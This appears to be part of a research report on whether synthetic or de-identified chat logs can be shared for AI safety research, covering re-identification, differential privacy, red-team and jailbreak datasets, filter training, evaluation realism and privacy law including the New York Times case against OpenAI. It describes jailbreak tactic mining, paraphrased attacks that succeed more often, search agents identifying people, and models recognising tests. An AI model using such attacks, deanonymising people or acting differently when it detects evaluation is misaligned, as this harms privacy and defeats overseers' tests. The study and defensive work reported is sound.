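In the example of surrogate substitution, Marta Velling became Helen Marsh, a school nurse. If a real school nurse has that name, a reader could conclude that her brother has gambled away his flat.

Suppose one person in 200,000 has a particular full name and one in 5,000 is a school nurse. In a country of 60 million, about 300 people have the name, and the expected number who are also school nurses is 0.06. A match is therefore unlikely for any one transcript, but 100,000 invented speakers with names and jobs this rare would produce about 6,000 matches with real people. Giving each speaker a real town of 12,000 people would reduce this to about one match, but that person would be easy to find and the match would seem very convincing.

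Standard risk measures ignore the harm from false matches or count those matches as a sign of safety. *Two-Phase Data Synthesis for Income* (2020) reports the share of unique matches that are wrong, and treats a higher share as a sign of lower risk. Both methods it tested got a perfect score because every unique match was wrong. An attacker who trusted such a match would attribute someone else's answers to the target. El Emam and colleagues similarly reduce their risk estimate because attackers could verify few of their suspected matches. Some of those matches were false, and in other cases the attacker couldn't reach the person to check. But an employer or a stalker might act on a match without checking it.

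Search-enabled agents also misidentify people. In the AgentDoxx tests, when an agent had the right person in its search results but settled on another answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. Wen and Li conclude that misdirecting an attacker only shifts the harm to someone else.

According to *Guidelines for Producing Useful Synthetic Data* (2017), the Scottish Longitudinal Study labels its synthetic files as false, partly because an apparent disclosure can damage the data holder even when there is no real risk. Researchers also have to sign a confidentiality agreement and destroy the data when their project ends. However, Raab and colleagues note that an intruder might think a label such as "Fake Data" is a cover-up. After surrogate substitution, labelling the whole transcript as false would also be untrue, since most of it is real and the software will have missed some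 names.

Leaving out surnames would make bystanders harder to find, but any real surname the software missed would then stand out. A better precaution is to search for each combination of invented name, job and place before release and replace any that match a real person. Tests of a defence should also count the people attackers misidentify, as Wen and Li recommend.

### A person whom many users describe

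Information about a person can remain in other people's messages after everything that person wrote is deleted. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. Bob tells Charlie, so the news stays in Bob's messages even if all of Alice's are removed. They also found a real email in which an Enron employee had sent their wife's social security number to a colleague.

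Differential privacy has the same gap if the developer applies it to account holders. Suppose 30 residents of Harrow Creek each ask a chatbot for help with a complaint about the same planning officer, whom they accuse of taking bribes. The officer has never used the chatbot. As with Tom's debts, the epsilons of everyone who writes about him add up, so his epsilon is 30 times theirs. The table shows how certain an attacker who starts with even odds could become:

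| Epsilon for each user | Maximum certainty about one user | Epsilon for the officer | Maximum certainty about the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3 | 95.3% |
| 1/30 | 50.8% | 1 | 73.1% |

These are upper limits, but the tests on the Enron emails showed that repetition also makes actual leaks easier to detect. The 30 residents would word their complaints differently, which should help, but the officer's name and the accusation would recur.

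Information can be unsafe to publish even when many people have shared it. Brown and colleagues note that more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing anything. A rule that drops any topic with fewer than 30 reports would keep the accusation against the officer. When Facebook prepared data about web addresses that users had publicly shared more than about 100 times, it still removed text matching common patterns for email addresses and phone numbers, because a web address can contain personal data.

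In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) propose attributing each record to everyone involved. An email would count towards the totals for its sender and every recipient. A program then selects records so that nobody appears in more than a set number. With a limit of three, an epsilon of 1/3 for each chat would give the officer an epsilon of 1, but the program would discard at least 27 of the 30 complaints. The selection also favours records that involve few people, so it would underrepresent chats about families and workplaces.

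This method suits emails better than chats. An email lists its sender and recipients, but in a chat, software would have to work out that "the planning officer" and "him at the council" are the same man. The guarantee also holds only if the program selects records without looking at their content, and a chat mentions the officer only in its content.

### How protection weakens after publication

A developer may publish new versions of a dataset or give different versions to different researchers. Suppose its software invents new names each time, so Marta is Helen Marsh in the first version and Jane Cole in the second, but her brother is Tom in both because the software missed his name. Anyone comparing the versions can see that "Tom" is probably real. Two rewritten versions can also reveal more together than either does alone, for example if one keeps Marta's job and the other keeps the fact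 that her town has only one school.

Withdrawals cause a related problem. If a developer removes a chat at the user's request and reissues the dataset, anyone with the old copy can see which transcript is missing.

Differential privacy at least makes the erosion measurable, because the epsilons of successive releases add up. Four quarterly releases with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined epsilon of at most 4. Kifer and colleagues describe two ways to manage this when several research groups want access. The groups can share one privacy budget, which holds even if they pool their results but soon runs out. Or each group can have its own budget and sign a contract not to share results, but then the protection depends partly on people honoring the contract. Dwork adds that privacy loss accumulates across databases. A company that tracks its own releases still can't know what its users' other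 chatbot providers have published.

New public information can also expose someone in a dataset that hasn't changed, for example when a scientist publishes a paper they had described in an interview. Attackers' tools improve as well. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 15.4% of the people in the AgentDoxx transcripts with false facts inserted. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 46.2% at its highest reasoning setting and 34.3% with no extra reasoning. Part of the gap may be because GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model and GPT-5.6 Terra is a more capable type, but anyone who had tested the transcripts only with the older model would have badly underestimated the current risk.

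A differential privacy guarantee doesn't weaken over time, because it holds whatever else the attacker knows and whatever anyone later does with the published output. For other methods, the developer can repeat the attacks as new models appear, but this is of limited use if the developer can't recall data it has already released. Wen and Li decided not to publish the AgentDoxx transcripts or the answers, and are designing a service that would let researchers run tests without receiving the files.

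### What the developer keeps

The original chats still exist after a synthetic version is published, and someone who stole them would not need to attack the synthetic version. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, notes that courts can subpoena chatbot conversations, which lack the legal confidentiality of conversations with a therapist. Companies also hold fuller histories than users can see, and already keep some logs under court order.

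Surrogate substitution creates another sensitive file, the table that links real names to invented ones. A breach of that table could undo the substitution in every transcript. But if the developer deletes it, later releases will use different invented names, and any real names the software missed will stand out because they stay the same. The developer could instead calculate each invented name from the real one with a secret key, but anyone who obtained the key could test guesses at the real names. The method that Ganesh and colleagues propose creates a similar file, a record of who appears in whose messages, that must stay confidential. Testing the data with a search-enabled agent can also leave a log full of names.

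The fitted generator is a third target for attackers. When El Emam and colleagues calculated low risks for synthetic hospital and COVID-19 data, they assumed that the data holder would never share the generator. The canary tests also showed that a model that writes text is much easier to attack than its output. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which researchers recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from the language model GPT-2 just by querying it.

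Private fine-tuning limits this leak and Private Evolution avoids it, but neither protects the original records. If a generator has no privacy guarantee, the simplest protection is to delete it once it has produced the data. The developer could then no longer test the generator against new attacks, but could still test the published text.

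## Is synthetic data still useful for AI safety research?

Every method that hides people in a transcript also removes information a researcher might want. Holders of government records decide how much loss is acceptable based on what the data is for. Raab, McCall and Cavin (2025), in *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data*, distinguish three purposes. Researchers who only want to write and test code need the right columns and codes, but not the relationships between columns. Training new researchers requires moderately realistic data. Planning an analysis requires the closest possible copy, because preliminary results can influence the final ones. AI safety researchers have other purposes, with equally varied requirements.

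### Four uses of the same logs

Reproducing an attack requires its exact words. Surrogate substitution usually preserves them, unless a name is part of the attack, as in a request for insults about a particular teacher. Rewriting may stop the attack from working, and full synthesis produces a different attack.

Estimating how common a misuse is requires real proportions, but outsiders don't have to read any transcripts, because the developer can count the cases and publish the total. Adding enough noise to give each conversation an epsilon of 1 typically changes a count by about one, which hardly matters if the count is 500. Synthetic transcripts are a worse source because their proportions depend partly on the generator. However, the developer chooses which categories to count, so outsiders can't use the counts to look for a misuse the developer hasn't thought of.

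A filter (a classifier that blocks harmful requests or replies) needs many varied examples, including harmless ones that look harmful. The examples don't have to be real, so full synthesis suits this purpose best.

Judging an agent's conduct is the hardest task to do with synthetic data. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name. If software had replaced the real name with an unrelated one, readers of the log could not have seen why the model was confused. Tone can matter too. OpenAI had models search real conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and found that conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Some of the signs were subtle shifts in tone, which rewriting could easily remove.

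### Training filters on invented attacks

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an early example of synthetic red-team data based on real chats. The researchers took about 16,850 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which users had tried to jailbreak a model (get it to ignore its safety rules). They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the rest for these and other tactics, and found 105,438 instances in about 5,700 groups. Finally, language models combined two to seven tactics at a time with newly generated harmful requests.

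The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with responses. A tactic such as "cloaking harm in humor" reveals nothing about who used it. But GPT-4 also copied an excerpt for each tactic, and a developer who used this method on private logs would have to keep those excerpts confidential.

The researchers trained the same small model on different mixtures of data:

| Training data | Direct harmful requests that succeed | Jailbreaks from another collection that succeed | WildJailbreak test attacks that succeed | Harmless look-alikes refused |
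|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data without refusals | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| General data and earlier public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| General data and WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| General data and WildJailbreak's harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

The 14.0% is a better guide to new attacks than the 1.7%, because the WildJailbreak test prompts came from the same process as the training data. A filter also needs harmless examples, because without them the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks (last row). The poor performance of the earlier public data doesn't prove that synthetic data is better than real data. The researchers suspected that the older datasets, designed for comparing pairs of answers, were unsuited to this kind of training.

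Later projects moved further from the original chats. *X-Teaming* (2025) took 10,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak and used language models to develop them into 30,695 conversations averaging about five turns. It replaced the harmful replies with refusals where an attack had succeeded.

Other developers start from written rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a model generate examples of both. Additional harmless examples came from contractors, not from users' chats. With filters trained on these examples, a version of Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without the filters. The filters also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

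The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no one found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

Small filters can also do well. *BARRED* (2026) reports that compact models trained only on synthetic data, generated from a policy and a few unlabelled examples, were more accurate than much larger general models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a filter trained on 1.26 million prompts generated from 46 sets of rules. Across seven benchmarks, its smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. It had the best average score of the open filters tested, some of which were over 30 times its size.

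Several of these projects still needed real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat to set how readily their filters should flag a conversation, and human red-teamers discovered two types of attack that could evade the earlier system. Astroware found that generated prompts tend to be too clean, too explicit and longer than requested, so it based the style of each prompt on real or benchmark examples. A developer that used private chats for this would have to check that the output did not repeat phrases from them.

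Testing a filter only on synthetic data can hide serious failures. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrates this with a classifier deliberately trained to classify synthetic images correctly and real ones incorrectly. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that classifiers trained on real medical images recognised synthetic examples more easily than real ones. Text may behave differently, but a final internal test on real conversations is a sensible precaution for developers.

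### Attacks that survive paraphrase

Whether a rewritten attack still works depends on what made it work. Some defences paraphrase each incoming prompt to try to disrupt attacks, so they give a rough idea of how rewriting would affect a red-team dataset.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence against attacks that rely on their meaning. On average, the attacks succeeded in 16.0% of conversations after paraphrasing, compared with about 13.3% before. Against Phi-4, a vulnerable model, the success rate rose from 24% to 32%. Paraphrasing may occasionally reword a request in a way the model has not learned to refuse. A rewritten dataset can therefore contain working attacks, including some more effective than the originals, so removing the personal data does not make it safe to publish.

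*GuardrailAgent* (2026) found the opposite effect. GPT-4o-mini replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, to make them look less like known attacks. Only 1.4% of the altered prompts got through the whole defence and succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the originals. That comparison partly reflects the filters, which stopped most of the altered prompts before they reached the target model. But among the prompts that reached the model, 42% of the altered ones (20 of 48) succeeded, compared with about 71% of the originals. The substitutions probably damaged whatever made some of the attacks effective.

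Rewriting would presumably ruin attacks that consist of gibberish strings found by automated search. These contain no personal data, so a developer can leave them unchanged. For other attacks, the developer can run the original and the rewrite on the same model and record whether the rewrite still works.

### Why rare cases disappear

Safety researchers often want the most unusual conversations in a dataset, which privacy methods are designed to hide. Raab and colleagues recommend merging or removing rare categories, such as birthplaces shared by fewer than five people, before releasing synthetic records. In red-team data, a category that small might be a new kind of attack.

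Differential privacy, by definition, limits how much a rare attack in the data can affect a generator's output. Suppose a generator would produce a certain unusual attack 1% of the time without having seen it. If one real conversation contains the attack and epsilon is 1 for each conversation, the generator can produce it at most 2.7% of the time (e¹ × 1%). Improving the generator can't change this limit. If five conversations contain the attack, the limit is e⁵ × 1%, or about 148%, so the guarantee no longer restricts how often the generator can produce the attack, though the noise might still hide it.

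In practice, synthetic data also reproduces common texts more faithfully. Bao and colleagues found that a real instruction had a closer synthetic match when more of the other real instructions had a similar meaning. The system also sets a minimum group size, which was 30 or more in the main experiments and would remove a new misuse that only 20 users had discovered.

Small synthetic datasets miss rare cases even without noise. If a type of misuse occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and the generator preserves that rate, a set of 2,000 synthetic conversations has only a 2% chance of including it. Large samples of real data have the same problem to a lesser degree. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs about three times in 100,000.

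A developer can partly make up for this by searching the real data for unusual cases and describing them in general terms, as WildTeaming did with tactics. Someone then has to judge whether each description could still identify a person. The real red-team datasets may also lack context. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia and Oguine, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who design or evaluate these datasets, and concludes that they tend to overlook the context and the particular user when they think about risk.

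### Invented users and artificial tests

Researchers often test agents with a language model playing the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their details at once and rarely sounded frustrated. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of objecting. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

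Zhou and colleagues found that this made the agent look more successful than it was with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were also playing a role, so real customers may differ from simulated users even more.

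Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some safety evaluations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the full text of runs and asked whether each was a test. It classified 98.9–100% of runs in six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. None of the six groups consisted of chats generated to resemble real ones, and such chats might be harder to recognise as tests.

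Some artificial tests seem less obvious. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in normal use, except in the jailbreak test. The report notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Williams and colleagues used real ChatGPT conversations instead of inventing users. They removed identifying details and had a new model write only the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the resulting conversations as tests, almost the same as for real conversations. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It still made large errors, including one predicted rate that was 21 times too low. Because the method needs real users' words, OpenAI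 kept the conversations private and published only rates and comparisons.

Outside researchers can do the same with WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll found that estimates based on it for recent OpenAI models were, on average, within a factor of about three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures related to agents' work, which WildChat's short chats rarely involve.

Wholly synthetic tests may be good enough for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll had a model judge the replies of 15 models to WildChat prompts, and compared the results with those from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations. Both methods covered 11 of the models, and they put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. But both may mainly reflect common faults, so this is weak evidence that synthetic tests find rare and serious ones.

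Synthetic agent logs need realistic tool outputs as well as realistic users. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tool outputs in logs of coding work by OpenAI's employees. A second model compared each artificial run with the real one and confused the two only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the first model could consult the original log, the code as it was at the time, past tool outputs and read-only versions of network services. The realism therefore came from the private data, and convincing outputs might repeat some of it.

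### Two blood tests that lost their connection

Steps in an agent's log depend on the steps before them. Patient records have the same structure, which a differentially private generator can destroy. Perkonoja (2020), in *Generating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data with the PrivBayes Method*, tested such a generator on the records of 2,890 Finnish diabetes patients. Each record had seven columns, including results of the same blood sugar test at two different times.

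PrivBayes first works out which columns depend on which, with some randomness to protect privacy. It then estimates how likely each value is, given the columns it depends on, adds noise to those estimates and uses them to generate new patients. Perkonoja generated 27 datasets with epsilons from 1 to 3. On average, the correlation between the two blood tests was 0.75 lower than in the real data, leaving almost none. The second result depended on the first in only one dataset, where the program had merged the first results into four ranges too broad to preserve the connection. No dataset supported the same conclusions as the real one in a standard analysis of repeated measurements, and Perkonoja judged the data not good enough to use.

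The main obstacle was probably the number of patients. For one column to depend on another, PrivBayes needs at least

n = 2 × p × θ × a × b / ε₂

patients. Here p is the number of columns, a and b are the numbers of different values in the two columns, θ is the desired ratio of information to noise, and ε₂ is the part of epsilon spent on estimating the values. The two blood tests had 118 and 110 different values. With the least demanding settings that Perkonoja tried (θ = 1 and ε₂ = 2.4), preserving their connection in full detail would take about 75,700 patients, 26 times as many as the study had.

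If two successive steps in an agent's log could each take 10,000 forms, the same formula would require about 583 million logs. Neural networks need far fewer because they also learn from similar cases, so this figure doesn't apply to every generator. But few developers will have enough logs of a rare kind of incident to hide each log with noise and still show how one step led to the next.

### Choosing the least revealing form

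For each purpose, the table lists the form of data that reveals the least about people while still serving that purpose. Where the table lists real text, the developer would also have to limit who can read the text, because masking and substitution leave many people identifiable.

| Research purpose | Least revealing form that still works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing analysis code | Invented records in the right format | Results have no meaning |
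| Training a filter against known misuse | Full synthesis from written rules | Final testing needs real conversations |
| Training a filter against new tactics | Full synthesis guided by tactics found in real chats | Someone must study the real chats first |
| Ranking models by general behaviour | Fully synthetic tests | May miss rare, serious failures |
| Estimating how common a known misuse is | Counts with added noise | The developer chooses the categories |
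| Comparing how different groups use AI | Rewritten transcripts | AURA, for example, lost about a quarter or more of the paired facts such comparisons need |
| Reproducing an attack that relies on its meaning | A rewritten attack, tested against the original | Success rate may rise or fall |
| Reproducing an attack that relies on exact wording | The original attack, with surrogates for names that don't affect it | The writer's style and topics remain |
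| Predicting a new model's failures in ordinary use | Real conversations without direct identifiers, kept by the developer, with only rates published | Outsiders must rely on the developer or on older public chats |
| Judging an agent's conduct | The original log | Exposes everyone mentioned in it |

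## When does the law treat synthetic transcripts as anonymous?

Privacy law generally stops applying to data once nobody can be identified from it, so a developer can publish anonymous transcripts far more freely than ones that contain personal data. A synthetic transcript may still count as personal data, depending on what the text reveals, who receives it and how much effort it would take to identify someone.

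### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, part of its preamble, the data holder must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the holder or anyone else to identify someone. Relevant factors include cost, time and technology. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about the IP addresses of visitors to German government websites, the EU's Court of Justice held that a method of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate effort. The test has no numerical threshold like the 0.09 used for clinical trial data.

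In 2014, Europe's data protection authorities published three criteria for judging anonymisation. They asked whether someone could single out one person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer one fact about a person from others. If the answer to any of these is yes, the holder has to examine the risk of identification in detail. Here is how the criteria might apply to Marta Velling's message to the gambling helpline:

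| Form | Singling out | Linking | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate substitution | Her story still stands out | Her wording and her brother's debt could connect her three chats | Anyone who recognises her learns about the debt |
| Rewriting | Harder, but one released chat is still hers | Harder, because the wording has changed | Possible if enough of the story remains |
| Full synthesis | Possible only if the generator repeats a rare detail | No released chat is hers | General patterns may still apply to her |

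The last entry, the inference criterion, is awkward for synthetic data because, read literally, it would count against any dataset with useful patterns, as Dalenius's definition of disclosure does.

Even if the generated chats are anonymous, the GDPR still applies to the real ones, and the developer needs a legal basis for training a generator on them. The generator may itself be personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it is insignificant.

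### Coded comments and the people who receive them

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice considered free text from which the writers' names had been removed. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular for comments on possible compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told them.

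The Court held that an opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it, so the EDPS did not have to analyse each comment to show that it related to its author. But it held that coded data is not personal data for everyone in all cases. The comments could be anonymous for Deloitte if Deloitte had no realistic way to identify who wrote them. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it still had to tell them about likely recipients when it collected the comments. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

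A developer that removes names from chats but keeps the account records is in the SRB's position. Even if the chats are anonymous for an outside laboratory, they remain personal data for the developer, which must tell users who the possible recipients are. This reasoning helps a developer much less if it publishes the chats. The Court noted that data can become personal when its holder makes it available to someone with the means to identify people, and anyone might download a public file.

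In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, arguing that it went further than the Court's case law and would weaken protection. The proposal would become law only if the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. The board has been working on new anonymisation guidance, and in December 2025 it consulted interested groups about how the judgment should affect that guidance.

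### What regulators say about synthetic data

Guidance from three other countries, including the UK and Singapore, deals directly with synthetic data, and Pilgram and colleagues quote the main passages. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2023 that synthetic data "does not inherently provide output privacy". It tells data holders to focus on how identifiable people are in the synthetic data. Singapore's regulator warned in 2024 that synthetic data can leak information about people in the original dataset, and advised data holders to assess the risk of re-identification.

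South Korea's regulator, also in 2024, accepted that fully synthetic data may be anonymous or pseudonymous, depending on how safe the holder shows it to be. Pseudonymous data is still personal data because someone with additional information can connect it to a person. The holder must verify safety quantitatively and qualitatively, according to the translation by Pilgram and colleagues. Two developers could therefore use the same generator on different chats and end up with different legal obligations.

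Pilgram and colleagues note that the law in most places allows anonymous data to carry a very small remaining risk. It is hard to show that the risk from synthetic data is that small, because experts have not agreed on a limit.

### Two American routes for health records

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its health privacy rules, HIPAA, give hospitals and other covered organisations two ways to de-identify records.

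The first requires the organisation to remove 18 listed types of identifier, including names, email addresses, record numbers, IP addresses, most places smaller than a state, and dates more precise than a year. The list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

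If a clinic covered by HIPAA ran the gambling helpline, it would have to remove Marta's name, Tom's name and Harrow Creek from her message. It could keep the details that she was born in 1984, works as a school nurse in a town with one school, and has a brother who borrowed against his flat. The list's final item, any other unique identifying characteristic, might cover some of these details, but masking software would probably leave them in.

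Under the second route, an expert in statistical methods must find and document that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify someone, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. This suits transcripts better because the expert can consider the whole transcript and who will read it. However, the rule gives no figure for "very small". Counting similar records doesn't work for transcripts, so the expert would probably have to test them with attacks.

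Neither route automatically covers chat logs, because HIPAA applies only to healthcare providers, insurers, data clearinghouses and the contractors that handle health data for them. It usually doesn't cover a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, even if the user describes a diagnosis. A developer can follow either route as a precaution, but it might still violate state privacy laws or its own promises to users.

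### When a search costs less than a dollar

A search-enabled agent can now trace some interviews in minutes for less than 50 cents. A data holder's argument that nobody is reasonably likely to trace an ordinary interview is therefore much weaker than it was when tracing took days. The same change affects HIPAA's expert, who will find it hard to describe information as not reasonably available when an agent can find it so cheaply.

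The agents identified only 3–4% of the Interviewer participants, but European law protects each identifiable person, so the low rate doesn't make those participants' transcripts anonymous. The dataset probably contains both anonymous and personal transcripts, and the developer can't easily tell which are which without attempting the attack.

One could also reply that the law or a contract forbids re-identification. In the UK, for example, knowingly re-identifying de-identified personal data without the data holder's consent can be a crime. *Breyer* gives this argument some support, since a prohibited means of identifying people may not be reasonably likely to be used. The argument is stronger when the holder knows who has the data than when anonymous users in many countries can download it.

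GDPR Recital 26 refers to both the technology available at the time and technological developments, so transcripts that were anonymous on release may later become personal data. This is most likely for real chats that were lightly rewritten or had identifying details replaced with surrogates. Developers have the strongest legal case for anonymity when the dataset is fully synthetic and they have tested it for leaks from the real chats.

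### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In a New York copyright case, a court ordered the transfer of chat logs without having to decide whether they were anonymous. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and several other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, these included chats that users had chosen to delete.

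The publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. In October 2025, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On November 7, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, reasoning that even conversations unrelated to the articles could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

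OpenAI objected in a letter to Wang, quoted by Willison (2025), that courts don't let people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. Wang took users' privacy interests into account but found that three safeguards protected them sufficiently:

- **A smaller sample.** OpenAI held tens of billions of logs and had to hand over 20 million.
- **De-identification.** OpenAI would remove personal information with its own software.
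- **A protective order.** The court restricted what the publishers could do with the logs.

Sampling reduces the chance that any one conversation is included, but it protects frequent users less. If OpenAI had 20 billion logs, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and a user with 500 conversations would have about a 39% chance that at least one was in the sample (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The protective order gives more protection to people whose chats are selected, but a public release would not have one. The decision therefore only weakly supports publishing de-identified chats.

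District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps, but Stein considered the privacy interests weaker here because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep them. He also found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. His reasoning about voluntary disclosure doesn't extend to people such as Marta's brother, whom users write about without asking their permission.

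By then, the parties were also arguing about the de-identification. OpenAI had delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing on January 15, Wang estimated that there were over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable", according to the publishers' July 9 motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI had described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

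The publishers complain that this version still hides many of their names and web domains, which makes it harder to search for their articles. If they are right, the software removed information the recipients needed, and doing so may not have protected users.

The sample also grew in March 2026, when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to block copied text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). With the first 20 million, that makes up to 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million the publishers originally wanted. The first safeguard therefore became much weaker within months.

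In their July motion, the publishers say OpenAI had already de-identified 78 million conversations for its own research by June 2023, yet told the court that such data would be difficult to prepare and search. OpenAI told them in May 2026 that this collection had been available for inspection since April 2025. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of logs and replacing about 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample of 20 million. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on that sample, find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying, instruct the jury accordingly, and award costs.

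These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI called them "blatantly false" in a statement to PYMNTS (*OpenAI Accused of Lying to Court in Newspaper Lawsuit*, 2026). In its August response, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also says it has complied with the order to produce the logs, and that access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations.

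OpenAI has since used the disputed sample as evidence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes an October 23 brief in which OpenAI says that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. Whether that rate holds for ChatGPT as a whole depends partly on the effect of the deletions, replacements and redactions that the publishers dispute.

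The court had not ruled on the main copyright question by November 2, 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's list of the year's filings and rulings, which runs to October 30, includes no decision on the July sanctions motion, though the company might have left out a ruling against it.

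## What release procedure could AI developers take over from patient data?

The court in the New York case had to improvise conditions for one enormous set of logs. Holders of health records usually set conditions in advance, offering the same data in several forms with stricter rules for the more revealing ones.

### How health data is shared in tiers

Anyone can download the least revealing files. NHS England publishes artificial hospital records that a program builds from anonymous summaries of each column in the real data, as Raab and colleagues describe. These files are useful only for writing and testing code.

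A licensed extract is a copy of real records that researchers analyse on their own computers after signing an agreement. Researchers get the 2014 collection of hospital notes this way. The organisation that releases the records has to rely on the agreement, because it can't see what researchers do with their copies.

The most detailed records stay in a secure environment. Researchers work on the data holder's system, often without internet access, and staff check every result before it leaves. The lack of internet access would be a major safeguard for transcripts, because agents identify far fewer people when they can't search the web.

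UK data holders use a framework called the Five Safes to decide who can access which data. Kokosi and colleagues list the five as safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. The holder asks whether the project is a proper use of the data, whether the researchers are trustworthy, whether the setting prevents misuse, how much the data itself reveals, and whether the results are safe to publish. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so a holder may allow detailed records in a locked room but not on a website.

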